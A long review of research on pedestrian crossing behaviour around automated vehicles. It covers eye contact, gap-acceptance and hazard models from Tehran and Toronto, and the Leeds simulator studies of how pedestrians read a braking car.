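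The photographs may understate what people can see, because a participant looking at a still picture on a home computer has less information than someone at the roadside, who can watch a head turn. In Delft, most participants said they had noticed the newspaper before deciding, even though the car was still about 17 to 26 m away on average when they stepped back. However, a newspaper is much larger than a pair of eyes, and participants reported this from memory at the end of the experiment.

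The timing argument also depends on the car not slowing down. If it stops or crawls, the pedestrian can wait until the driver is a few metres away and clearly visible. AlAdawy and colleagues cite Dey and Terken, who argued that pedestrians look for the driver's eyes only when a car behaves unexpectedly. The two people who walked round the Stanford car looked for the driver's eyes when it behaved unexpectedly.

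Explicit signals seem to be rare in ordinary traffic as well. *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports observations of 989 pedestrian interactions at junctions without signals in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Fewer than 4 per cent of pedestrians and 3 per cent of drivers used hand or head gestures. Roadside observers can count waves more easily than brief glances, so these figures are weak evidence about eye contact.

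### Reassurance without a change in behaviour

The evidence for eye contact is stronger when researchers ask people how safe they feel. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), online participants watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They held it down more of the time when the driver made eye contact, and their responses changed when the driver started or stopped looking. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues describe a field study by Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues in which all 13 participants were willing to cross when the driver made eye contact. Most were unwilling when the driver's seat was empty or the person in it was inattentive.

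Neither study had people cross. In a virtual reality experiment by Merat and colleagues, participants crossed in front of a car travelling at 30 mph with an attentive driver, a distracted driver or no driver. The researchers checked afterwards that participants could see who was in the car. Participants crossed the same way in all three conditions, but they rated control and risk differently when the driver was attentive than in the other two conditions.

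Together, these experiments suggest that pedestrians feel somewhat less reassured without eye contact, but that its loss usually does not change when they cross, as long as the car moves as they expect. They may most miss knowing that the vehicle has detected them. Merat and colleagues cite interviews with 664 people who had met slow automated vehicles in France, Greece and Switzerland. These people rated confirmation of detection highest among the messages they could imagine receiving from a vehicle.

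However, pedestrians may want that message without waiting for it. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), participants chose how they would cross in front of a driverless vehicle without an external display (lights, text or symbols that show pedestrians what the vehicle is doing). About 22 per cent said they would cross once they were sure the vehicle had detected them, while almost 63 per cent would wait for it to slow down or stop.

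### Studies with real robotaxis

Experiments with real AVs don't need to disguise a driver, although some of the cars still carry a person. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at a zebra crossing without lights, on a straight two-way road where commercial robotaxis operate. For 20 minutes, 33 participants crossed as often as they judged safe while a car from the Chinese company Pony.ai drove past repeatedly. The researchers told them that the car was fully unmanned, but it had a safety driver in the front seat, who never intervened.

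Participants trusted AVs more afterwards. Those who had said they often make mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, also reported higher trust. Chang and colleagues think this was because the cars always responded safely to such mistakes. If so, the least careful pedestrians may be at the greatest risk when an AV fails to respond.

Trust rose more among people who felt more comfortable interacting with AVs, but participants reported their comfort only after the 20 minutes of crossing, so it may have resulted from the good experience rather than caused the trust. The study also measured trust instead of crossing decisions, and it did not test an empty driver's seat because a safety driver was present.

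Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed residents of US cities where driverless cars operate. The most common responses to AVs were greater caution, letting the vehicle pass, and waving or gawking at it. Some road users exploited the cars' caution by cutting them off or crossing recklessly in front of them. Eye contact was the most common form of communication with human drivers that interviewees described, and people sometimes sought it even when the car had no operator. In the hidden-driver study *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), some pedestrians also gestured to a car with no visible driver, apparently to show that they wanted to cross or to thank it.

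*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) reports 23 cases, recorded in real traffic, of pedestrians hesitating in front of vehicles turning left at junctions. Nine involved AVs and 14 involved human drivers, although AVs were a small share of the vehicles. The AVs tended to keep a steady speed, while human drivers often slowed earlier. That difference could explain the hesitation even if the missing driver had no effect. The sample is also very small, and a vehicle turning at a junction poses a different problem from one going straight at a mid-block crossing.

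### What the vehicle can read from a pedestrian

The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues in which more drivers stopped at pedestrian crossings when the pedestrian looked them in the eye. Eye contact puts no such pressure on an AV, whose software can only treat the look as data and infer what it means. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish looking to see (checking the traffic) from looking to communicate (wanting the driver to notice), and the same turn of the head can serve either purpose.

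Eye contact is hard to measure. In *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact*, researchers used eye trackers to record the gaze of both the pedestrian and the person in the driver's seat of a stationary car, then detected eye contact by comparing each person's gaze with the line between the two people's eyes. *Algorithmic detection of eye contact in driver-pedestrian interactions* gives median eye contact durations of about half a second for standing pedestrians and 1.2 to 1.4 seconds for those crossing. Pedestrians on the street don't wear eye trackers, so at a distance an AV has to rely on coarser evidence, mainly head direction and the movement of the shoulders and legs.

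In *A distributed simulation study to investigate pedestrians' road-crossing decisions and head movements*, Lyu, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how useful head movements are. At the University of Leeds, they linked a walk-in virtual reality room to a driving simulator and recruited 25 pairs, each with one pedestrian and one driver. The pedestrian stood beside a single-lane road without signals and could cross between two cars approaching at 30 mph (48 km/h). Either the human driver or a program controlled the second car. Each pair completed 32 trials, and trackers on the pedestrian's glasses recorded head movements.

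When the second car braked, pedestrians crossed in 92 per cent of trials, whether the driver or the program was in control. When it did not brake, they crossed in 27.5 per cent of trials with the human driver and 19 per cent with the program. Some of the drivers may have caused that gap by slowing slightly, since the human drivers' average speed when the pedestrian set off was 26.8 mph, against 29.6 mph for the program. Head movements before crossing did not differ significantly between the two kinds of control, and participants said afterwards that they couldn't tell them apart. But the pedestrians never saw a driver in either case, so the experiment compares how the car moved under each kind of control and does not test the loss of eye contact.

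The timing of the head movements is more useful for predicting a crossing. Pedestrians who were about to cross turned their heads faster and more often than those who stayed on the kerb, and the difference appeared about two seconds before they stepped off. A comfortable stop from 50 km/h requires 1 to 2.5 seconds, so two seconds of warning would cover most of that range.

When the second car did not brake, the warning was shorter, with head-turning rising only in the last second. The pedestrians usually set off within about a second of the first car passing, when the second was still some 70 m away, and Lyu and colleagues think they were mainly watching the first car. These results are also averages over hundreds of laboratory trials recorded with trackers. An AV has to recognise the pattern in one person, through a camera, without mistaking every glance up the road for the start of a crossing.

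Other researchers have used head direction in prediction software. Lyu and colleagues cite one model whose error rate fell from 60.5 to 25.3 per cent when its designers added head orientation to information about movement. Another predicted crossings 0.56 seconds ahead instead of 0.13. Head movements are most useful while a person is standing still, when there is little leg or body movement for software to analyse. They may also help software predict the movements of people who don't walk in the usual way, such as wheelchair users.

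### Why a look does not mean that the person will wait

A pedestrian who has looked at the car and knows it is there may still cross, since most people who cross look too. Lyu and colleagues cite observations in which about 90 per cent of people crossing away from signals faced the approaching cars before and during the crossing. In the Leeds experiment, pedestrians faced the traffic for most of their wait, and more frequent head-turning marked a crossing.

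A pedestrian's look at the car helps predict a crossing only to the extent that people who will cross look more often than people who won't. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people at a kerb are about to cross, and that 90 per cent of those people look at the car, as do 80 per cent of the others. Then a look raises the probability of a crossing only from 30 to 33 per cent. The 90 per cent comes from observation and the other two inputs are assumed, but the result will be similar whenever both groups usually look.

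A look towards the car is evidence that a pedestrian is aware of it. The absence of a look is a reason for caution, because the pedestrian may step out without knowing that a car is coming. In Merat and colleagues' observations, only 72 per cent of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle as they crossed. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a field test of a driverless vehicle in a space shared with pedestrians, where many people first noticed the vehicle when it stopped.

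A pedestrian who has seen the car may still misjudge its speed or expect it to brake. Pedestrians are more likely to expect braking from an AV than from a conventional car, and may step out because they recognise a robotaxi, as some road users interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues did.

A person who looks and stands still may also be waiting for the car to yield. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, looked at approaching Waymo robotaxis, and waited to see whether they would stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen drove past him in a week. His count does not show how often this happens, or whether the software took his waiting as permission to go. A human driver could have misread him too, but Fowler could have tried to correct the driver with a wave.

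## The Toronto waiting-time experiment: predicting when a pedestrian steps off the kerb

A pedestrian at the kerb may cross at once, in ten seconds or not at all, and whether they look towards the car gives little indication of which they will do. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict the decision from the traffic. Most of their models calculate the probability that a pedestrian will cross in a gap of a given length between vehicles (gap acceptance).

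### A gap-acceptance formula from Tehran

Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar (2021), in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, filmed a marked three-lane crosswalk without signals in Tehran for 90 minutes. The 277 pedestrians in the video faced 1,359 gaps and accepted 760 of them. The researchers fitted a logistic model to these decisions. It adds up the influences on the decision to give a score, U, and converts the score into a probability, P:

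P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent. The score is the sum of these terms:

- −14.153, a constant
- 2.021 × the gap in seconds
- 1.817 × the pedestrian's walking speed in m/s
- 4.846 × the traffic flow in vehicles per second per lane
- 1.593 × the number of the lane, counting from the near side
- −0.089 × the seconds already spent waiting
- 0.797 if the person crosses lane by lane instead of waiting for all lanes to clear
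- −0.604 if the person is in a group
- 1.854 if the driver yields
- 1.158 if this is the first gap the person meets

Take someone alone who walks at the average speed of 1.37 m/s, has waited 5.3 seconds, and is about to enter the near lane in average traffic (0.462 vehicles per second). The person crosses lane by lane, has already let one gap pass, and no driver yields. Everything except the gap then adds up to −7.51, so U = −7.51 + 2.02 × gap. For a gap of 3 seconds, U is −1.44 and the probability of crossing is 19 per cent. For 4 seconds it is 64 per cent, and for 5 seconds 93 per cent. (These figures come from the equation because the percentages in the paper's text are inconsistent. The text gives 60 per cent for a 2-second gap but only 50 per cent for one of 2.75 seconds.)

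Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar tested the model on the quarter of the data they had held back, and it classified about 92 per cent of gaps correctly. Many of those gaps were probably easy to classify, since few people take a one-second gap or refuse an eight-second one. The coefficients also come from a single street, where vehicles averaged 25 km/h and most people crossed one lane at a time. In *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues (2019) cite field work in which 85 per cent of accepted gaps lasted 5.3 to 9.4 seconds.

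Vehicle speed had no significant effect in Tehran but did have one in the Boston area, where Terwilliger and colleagues analysed video from cars on ordinary trips. In 195 crossings, people left themselves less time in front of cars travelling at 20 to 30 mph than at 10 to 20 mph. In an online test with 66 participants, people overestimated how long a car at 30 mph would take to arrive. A pedestrian may therefore be more willing to step out in front of the faster of two cars that are the same number of seconds away, even though it needs more room to stop.

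An AV could not use the Tehran formula as it stands. Two of its inputs, walking speed and whether the person crosses lane by lane, are known only after the person has started crossing. The formula also applies to only one gap at a time and does not predict how long someone will wait at the kerb.

### The experiment in virtual reality

Kalatian and Farooq studied how long pedestrians wait before stepping off the kerb. Between April and September 2018, they recruited 180 people at a university, municipal buildings, a library and a summer school in the Toronto area. Participants wore a virtual reality headset that placed them on a sidewalk at a marked crosswalk without signals, and they crossed when they felt safe. Of the 160 who completed at least one trial, 113 were adults and 47 were children and teenagers.

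The researchers controlled nine variables: speed limit, minimum gap between vehicles, lane width, road type, traffic flow, time of day, weather, whether the traffic was automated, and how smoothly the AVs braked. They selected 90 scenarios from nearly 9,000 possible combinations and planned for each adult to face 15 of them, drawn at random, twice each. Some responses were lost to motion sickness or failure to follow the instructions, and the researchers removed dangerous crossings. This left 2,291 usable responses, about two thirds of the number planned.

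In 54 per cent of these, the person started to cross within two seconds. In 6 per cent, the wait was longer than 20 seconds. Kalatian and Farooq (2019), in *DeepWait*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment with 2,463 responses, give the average waits:

| Factor | Shorter average wait | Longer average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Human-driven only: 4.9 s | AVs only: 5.9 s; mixed: 6.9 s |
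| Traffic flow per lane | 530 an hour: 4.3 s | 1,100 an hour: 8.4 s |
| Speed limit | 50 km/h: 5.0 s | 30 km/h: 7.1 s |
| Lane width | 2.5 m: 4.8 s | 3 m: 6.6 s |
| Two-way road | With a median: 4.8 s | Without a median: 6.2 s |
| Age | 30 to 39: 4.3 s | Over 50: 9.1 s |

People waited about a second longer in front of AVs than human-driven cars, and about another second longer when the two were mixed. Kalatian and Farooq suggest that mixed traffic made participants less certain what each vehicle would do. In the virtual reality experiment by Merat and colleagues, however, people crossed the same way whether or not the car had a driver. The Toronto participants may have been reacting to an unfamiliar machine rather than to the absence of a driver, because the AVs also carried a lidar box on the roof and participants had learned to recognise them in training. Kalatian and Farooq did not ask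 participants afterwards whether they could tell the vehicles apart, and recommend that future studies do so.

Participants crossed sooner in faster traffic, perhaps because they judged gaps by distance rather than time. With 750 vehicles an hour in a lane, one passes every 4.8 seconds on average at any speed, but the average gap grows from 40 m at 30 km/h to 67 m at 50 km/h. People who judged by time would wait equally long at both speeds. Kalatian and Farooq also suggest that participants may have waited for the street to clear, which takes longer when vehicles are slow.

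### The hazard model

To connect the wait with its causes, Kalatian and Farooq used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed for the time until a patient recovers or dies. Here the event is the first step off the kerb. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still waiting step off. The Cox proportional hazards model, which David Cox published in 1972, splits it into two parts:

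h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(f(x))

In this formula, t is how long the pedestrian has waited and x is a list of facts about the person and the street. The baseline hazard, h0(t), describes how the rate changes as the wait goes on. The other part, exp(f(x)), raises or lowers the rate by the same factor at every moment.

In the standard version, f(x) is a weighted sum, β1x1 + β2x2 and so on, and each weight corresponds to a fixed multiplier called a hazard ratio. The weight for a median was 0.22, which gives a hazard ratio of 1.24. If 32 per cent of waiting pedestrians would step off in the next second on a road without a median, about 38 per cent would on a road with one.

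The simplest baseline assumes that everyone waiting has the same constant chance of stepping off the kerb in each unit of time. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (2018) explains that the number of people still waiting then falls exponentially. The Toronto waits don't fit this pattern. If 54 per cent leave within two seconds at a constant rate, only 0.04 per cent should still be waiting after 20 seconds, but 6 per cent were. Either people become less likely to cross the longer they wait, or the data mix quick crossers on empty roads with cautious people in heavy traffic. The function f(x) is supposed to account for this mixture.

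Kalatian and Farooq replaced the weighted sum with a neural network with three hidden layers of 90 units each. Unlike a weighted sum, which gives snow the same effect on everyone, a network can give it a larger effect on people over 50. A separate algorithm ranked the possible inputs by how well they distinguished long waits from short ones, and the best network used the top 19.

The researchers trained the network in the way Cox models are usually fitted. For each crossing k, the method calculates

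exp(f(x_k)) ÷ the sum of exp(f(x_j)) over all crossings j with a longer wait

and adjusts f to make these ratios as large as possible overall. The baseline hazard cancels out of the ratio. This is convenient, because nobody has to guess its shape, but it means that the training only teaches the network who is likely to cross before whom.

### What a score of 0.62 means

The concordance index, or C-index, measures how well a model ranks crossings by waiting time. It is the share of pairs of crossings in which the one with the higher predicted hazard had the shorter wait. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On test data, the linear Cox model scored 0.57 and the neural network scored 0.62.

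The network's advantage over chance is therefore 12 pairs in 100 instead of 7, a real improvement on a weak result. The test set had only about 460 responses, so by a rough calculation each score is uncertain by 0.03 either way. *DeepWait* reported scores of 0.64 and 0.58, but the 0.64 was the best result among 100 networks, measured on the same data used to choose between them. The later paper's 0.62 is the fairer figure because it comes from a separate test set. It may still be a little high, because the researchers seem to have divided the responses at random rather than by participant, so the network could learn a person's habits from some trials and be tested on that person's other trials.

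To decide when to brake, a vehicle needs the probability that a pedestrian will step off in the next two seconds. Even a much higher C-index would not provide this, because the C-index measures only how well the model ranks waiting times and would stay the same if every wait in the data were ten times longer. Calculating the probability also requires the baseline hazard. Kalatian and Farooq acknowledge this and leave the prediction of actual waiting times to future work.

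The inputs are also wrong for that purpose. Eleven of the 19 describe the person, and seven of those, such as car ownership and previous use of virtual reality, came from a questionnaire. Some personal facts are visible from a car, such as group size and luggage, which *Wait or cross* (2026), a study of pedestrians in front of automated truck platoons, lists among the factors that affect gap acceptance. But none of the 19 inputs gives the nearest car's current distance or describes the pedestrian's movements, although the equipment recorded head direction ten times a second. The inputs stay the same throughout a trial, so a gap opening cannot change the model's estimate.

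### What lengthened the wait

Kalatian and Farooq examined the network with SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides each prediction among the inputs. On average, traffic made up only of AVs lowered the hazard by about 35 per cent, and mixed traffic lowered it by about 41 per cent. Automation had no significant effect in the linear model. Snow, which reduced visibility, also lengthened the wait, as did wider lanes and denser traffic.

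Other results suggest caution. Participants who had used virtual reality before waited less, and this experience had a larger average effect than AV-only traffic, although it is unrelated to streets. Participants also waited less at night, but the simulated night changed only the colour of the sky.

The two papers disagree about how walking habits affect waiting time. The 2019 paper concludes that frequent walkers are more cautious, because people who walked to work waited 8.1 seconds on average and those who did not waited 5.6. The 2020 paper lists a lack of walking habits among the main causes of long waits, and its network associated walking to work with shorter ones. With only 113 adults, a few slow or fast individuals can determine such a result.

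Experiments elsewhere support some of the findings about the street. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual reality study of pedestrians and AVs in ports, a blocked view was the strongest predictor of a long wait, and time pressure shortened waits. But older participants started crossing sooner, unlike the over-50s in Toronto.

Pedestrians may wait less at the kerb on roads with a median partly because they do some of their waiting on the median. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) measured an average wait of 6.06 seconds at the kerb, and found that participants waited longer in the middle of the road when there was a median. An AV then also has to predict when a pedestrian will step off the median, which is where Elaine Herzberg began her crossing in Tempe.

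### The crossings that the experiment left out

The Toronto crosswalk was marked, so participants had reason to expect priority. The simulated cars also braked for anyone who stepped out. Some teenagers noticed and made a game of repeatedly stepping in front of a car to stop it, then moving back until it started again. Kalatian and Farooq expect people to do the same to real AVs, especially at low speeds. Adults had up to 30 trials to learn that the cars would stop, and may have crossed sooner as a result. Their waiting times apply, at best, to streets where vehicles always yield.

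The researchers also removed every crossing in which the time advantage, the margin between the two road users, was less than 1.5 seconds. In the earlier example at 50 km/h, the pedestrian clears the car's path 2.9 seconds after stepping off. For the crossing to stay in the data, a car that held its speed would have to be at least 4.4 seconds, or 61 m, away when the pedestrian stepped off. A comfortable stop takes 55 m, so the rule would remove every case in which that car needed to brake. Some closer crossings will have stayed in the data because the simulated cars slowed down.

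The rule may also distort the remaining data. In dense traffic, someone who steps off quickly is more likely to have a small margin, so the rule probably removes more short waits from dense traffic than from light traffic. Pedestrians in dense traffic would then look more patient than they were, and a vehicle relying on the model would be least prepared for an impatient pedestrian there.

Children and teenagers made up 29 per cent of those who completed a trial, but the analysis leaves them out because their reactions were too unpredictable. Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar cite research in which children judged vehicle speeds poorly and relied on the distance to the nearest car. A model could represent this pattern, and *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning* fits separate models for children, middle-aged people and elderly people.

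These exclusions suited the study's purpose, which was to advise planners on streets where people can cross safely and comfortably. But an AV will also meet children and adults who misjudge gaps, and a model fitted to adults who crossed safely has not been tested on them. A confident prediction that such a person will wait could be worse than no prediction. Where these pedestrians are likely, it is safer for the AV to drive slowly enough not to need the prediction, which in the earlier example means 30 km/h or less.

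### Newer models of the decision

The Toronto study showed that a neural network could improve on a linear hazard model, but researchers have since moved to models that follow the decision as the car approaches. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications on evidence accumulation in traffic, six of them about pedestrians crossing. In these models, a person collects noisy evidence for crossing and steps off when the total, D, reaches a boundary. Over a short time dt, the total changes by

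dD = v · dt + noise

where v depends on what the person sees, usually including the car's time to arrival. Unlike the inputs of the Toronto model, v changes from moment to moment, and the model produces a distribution of starting times.

Results for accumulation models are mixed so far. Bontje and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the model fitted better if people needed less evidence as the car came closer, and a 2026 study in which people doing a mental task responded more weakly to the evidence. But *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles* (Tian, Wei and Lyu, 2025), which deals with cars that brake, found that an accumulation model did worse than a simpler one. Most of the 28 publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed did not test their models beyond the data used to fit them, and 23 of the 28 share at least one author with the review.

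Other models start from what the pedestrian wants. Wang, Srinivasan and Jokinen (2025), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, treat people as making the best decision they can with imperfect eyesight. On this view, pedestrians who step out at shorter time gaps in front of faster cars may be responding reasonably to uncertain perception rather than making a mistake.

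*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several lanes and to the whole crossing. Its simulated pedestrian sees distances imprecisely, can change its decision every 0.3 seconds, and can stop, walk, run or step back. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), gaining 40 points for reaching the other side, losing 120 for a collision, and losing a little for every moment that passes. The trained pedestrian hesitates more in dense traffic and sometimes starts to cross and then retreats. Simulations can therefore use it to expose an AV to the kind of risky crossing that the Toronto researchers removed.

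The trained pedestrian was hit in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials, compared with 23.3 per cent for the simulator's standard pedestrian. Even the lower rate is too high to be realistic. The training covered only marked crosswalks and did not include pedestrians reasoning about hidden vehicles. The comparison with human behaviour mostly tested whether effects went in the right direction.

One of those effects is impatience, where people accept shorter gaps after a long wait. The 2026 paper presents its simulated pedestrian as impatient because, as time went on, the pedestrian was increasingly likely to have accepted a repeated gap at least once. That likelihood would rise even if the chance of accepting each gap never changed. In Tehran, real pedestrians who had waited another 20 seconds needed a gap about 0.9 seconds longer for the same probability of crossing. *Deconstructing Pedestrian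 Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) cites a combined analysis of earlier studies that found no significant effect of waiting time, and suggests that some people are waiting for a good opportunity. Cautious people also wait longer, so they are overrepresented among those still at the kerb after half a minute. An AV should not assume that someone who has waited a long time is about to step out, or that they will go on waiting.

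Developers have also begun to build such models into the vehicle's planning. The planner in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) uses both the length of the gap and changes in the vehicle's behaviour, so it can predict that a pedestrian will cross in a short gap if the vehicle is clearly yielding.

Recordings from real AVs could replace the headset, but they also have gaps. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026), from the Toronto laboratory, uses nuScenes, a public collection of AV sensor data from Boston and Singapore. Its model tries to predict, from one second to the next, whether each of 137 adults who crossed mid-block in front of the vehicle would speed up or slow down. The model was right 58 per cent of the time, compared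 with 52 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. The sample again leaves out children. It also includes only people who completed a crossing, so it cannot show how they differed from those who stayed on the kerb.

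## The Leeds braking experiments: how pedestrians read a slowing vehicle

A car that brakes for a pedestrian lengthens the gap in front of it and gives the pedestrian reason to think it will stop. An AV can count on the second effect only if pedestrians recognise the braking. Researchers at the University of Leeds have tested how well they recognise it.

Braking is an implicit signal, a movement that the car makes anyway and that other people can interpret. Explicit signals, such as a wave or a lit symbol, give information without changing how the car moves.

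### What an approaching car looks like

Pedestrians have to judge a car's speed and deceleration from how its image grows. A car 1.8 m wide, approaching at 50 km/h, fills about 1.5 degrees of the field of view when it is 70 m away, and grows by 0.3 degrees a second. At 20 m it fills about 5 degrees and grows by 3.6 degrees a second. Pedestrians have trouble seeing whether a distant car is slowing down because its image hardly grows.

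Tau is the size of the image divided by its rate of growth. For the car at 70 m, tau is 1.5 ÷ 0.3, or 5 seconds, which is the car's time to arrival. In principle, a person could get this from the image without knowing the car's size, distance or speed.

While the car keeps its speed, tau falls by one second every second. When the car brakes, tau falls more slowly. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, give the formula:

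rate of change of tau = (distance × deceleration ÷ speed²) − 1

The result is −1 for a car at constant speed and −0.5 for a car braking just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian. A value above −0.5 means the car will stop short of the pedestrian. If a car 55 m away at 50 km/h brakes at 2 m/s², the value is −0.43, and it will stop with 7 m to spare. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the value is −0.71, and it will still be moving when it reaches the pedestrian.

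When a car is going to stop short, the value rises steeply over the last few metres, so the evidence is clearest when the car is already close. Psychologists disagree about whether people use tau to judge collisions, and Tian and colleagues do not claim that their experiment settles the question.

### Early and late braking in a simulator

The experiment had 30 participants, aged 20 to 67. Each stood in a room with images projected on three walls and the floor, beside a virtual one-lane road with no markings that they could walk across. A car with nobody in it approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h and was either 3 or 6 seconds away when participants first saw it.

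The car either kept its speed, braked from the start at 0.6 to 2.7 m/s², or kept its speed for a while and then braked harder, at 1.6 to 5.7 m/s². Whenever it braked, it stopped 2.5 m from the participant. Each participant experienced all 18 combinations twice, which gave 1,080 trials in total.

Participants always crossed when the car braked. When it kept its speed, hardly anyone crossed if it had started 3 seconds away, but more than half did if it had started 6 seconds away. In the 6-second trials, many people set off almost at once, before they could have seen much sign of braking. The table shows how many did so, out of 60 trials in each case.

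| Car's initial speed | Car kept its speed | Car braked early | Car braked late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 40 km/h | 36 | 43 | 33 |
| 55 km/h | 37 | 44 | 44 |

The car's behaviour made no significant difference to these early crossings. People apparently set off because the gap looked long enough. More of them set off in front of faster cars, probably because they judged the gap by distance, as the Toronto participants may have done.

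People who did not cross at this first opportunity usually waited until the car had stopped or nearly stopped. Few crossed in between, when the gap was short but the car was not yet obviously stopping. The style of braking did affect these later crossings. More people set off before the car had stopped if it had braked early, whereas they tended to wait for a complete stop if it had braked late.

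Tian and colleagues conclude that early braking helps people cross earlier, but their main measure was the car's distance when the person set off, not the time. Early braking made people willing to cross in front of a moving car, but it did not necessarily save them time, because a car that brakes gently takes longer to stop. When the cars approached at 55 km/h from 6 seconds away, the early-braking car was still 6 m from the participant after 9.3 seconds, while the late-braking car had stopped after 8.3 seconds. Someone who stepped out in front of the first car before it stopped could therefore have left the kerb later than someone who waited for the second to stop.

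### Mistaking a slow car for a stopping one

In a second task, the same participants watched clips of the same approaches, cut off at four points, and said whether the car was stopping for them or passing. This produced 2,160 judgements. Participants recognised early braking better than late braking, even when tau was changing at a similar rate, perhaps because they had watched the car slow down for longer.

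Participants' most striking mistakes were about slow cars. When a car held a steady 25 km/h and started 6 seconds away, nearly 90 per cent at first thought it was stopping. When it started 3 seconds away, 65 per cent did. Participants made fewer of these mistakes when they saw more of the approach.

These percentages probably overstate the danger. The car stopped in two thirds of the scenarios, so participants had some reason to expect it, and they could not answer "don't know". More importantly, almost nobody had crossed in front of the slow car that started 3 seconds away, although most people judged from the first clip that it was stopping. Believing that a car will stop is evidently not enough to make people cross when it is that close. The mistake is more likely to matter when the gap is already nearly long enough to cross.

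Tian and colleagues advise developers to make AVs brake early and to avoid approaching pedestrians at a steady low speed. The second recommendation is in tension with the case for driving slowly where children may step out. But a car at 25 km/h can brake hard to a stop in about 7 m, including half a second's delay, so it has a good chance of stopping in time if a pedestrian misreads it. The same misreading in front of a car at 50 km/h would be much more dangerous.

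### A driver and a pedestrian in one simulation

The car in that experiment followed a fixed programme and could not respond to the participant. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, put a human driver in a linked simulator so that the driver and pedestrian reacted to each other. They recruited 32 pairs and analysed 1,279 encounters on a two-lane road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit, half at a zebra crossing and half where the road had no markings. The pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop when the car was 3 to 7 seconds away. The researchers told both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting.

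The encounters in which the pedestrian went first fell into two groups. In one, the driver braked early and very softly, at an average of about 0.18 m/s², and braking peaked when the car was about 72 m away. In the other, the driver braked late and hard, at about 2.88 m/s², and braking peaked at about 22 m. When the car went first, the driver typically touched the brakes at about 32 m but hardly slowed.

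The pedestrians in the first group probably weren't responding to the braking. At 0.18 m/s², a car loses less than 1 km/h each second. For a car at 48 km/h and 72 m away, the rate of change of tau would be −0.93, almost the same as for a car that isn't braking. The car would also be more than 5 seconds away, so these pedestrians may have just accepted a long gap, like the people who set off at once in the other Leeds experiment.

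The second group is better evidence that braking leads people to cross, since a car that brakes at 2.88 m/s² from 48 km/h loses half its speed in a little over two seconds. Yang and colleagues also found that harder braking made crossing more likely after they controlled for gap length. Zebra markings no longer had a significant effect of their own once the analysis included the driver's behaviour. Drivers braked harder at zebra crossings, and pedestrians seem to have responded mainly to the braking, although the markings still made them more willing to cross in the shortest gaps.

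Late, hard braking made people wait in the first experiment and go first in the second. Both results can be true because the second experiment recorded who went first, not how long the pedestrian hesitated.

Drivers also moved farther from the pedestrian's side when they went first (about 24 cm) than when they gave way (about 15 cm). Yang and colleagues suggest that this carries over from walking, where a person who gives way tends to pass behind the other. This 9 cm difference would be hard to see from the kerb, but an AV that swings wide to leave more room could look as if it is not going to stop.

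Cause and effect are harder to separate here than with a programmed car. Yang and colleagues counted braking only until the pedestrian began to cross, but a pedestrian who leans forward or moves towards the road before then might make the driver brake. Pedestrians also became bolder over repeated encounters, especially when the gap was 3 or 4 seconds, perhaps because they had not been hit.

### How a belief about the car changes

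If people combine what they see over several moments, a mathematical model of that process might predict when an AV's braking will be clear to them. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation* (Tzigieras, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Leeds, builds such a model from the clips that the 30 participants judged. Participants had also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9, and Tzigieras used these ratings to turn the answers into probabilities. An answer of "stopping" with a confidence of 9 counts as a 100 per cent belief that the car is stopping, and one with a confidence of 5 counts as a 75 per cent belief.

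The first model uses Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence:

new belief = (old belief × S) ÷ (old belief × S + (1 − old belief) × N)

S measures how well the latest observation fits a car that is stopping, and N how well it fits a car that is not. The belief starts at 50 per cent. In the better of two versions, the observation is the rate of change of tau. The pedestrian expects this rate to be around −0.5 if the car is stopping and around −1 if it is not, with a wide spread in both cases.

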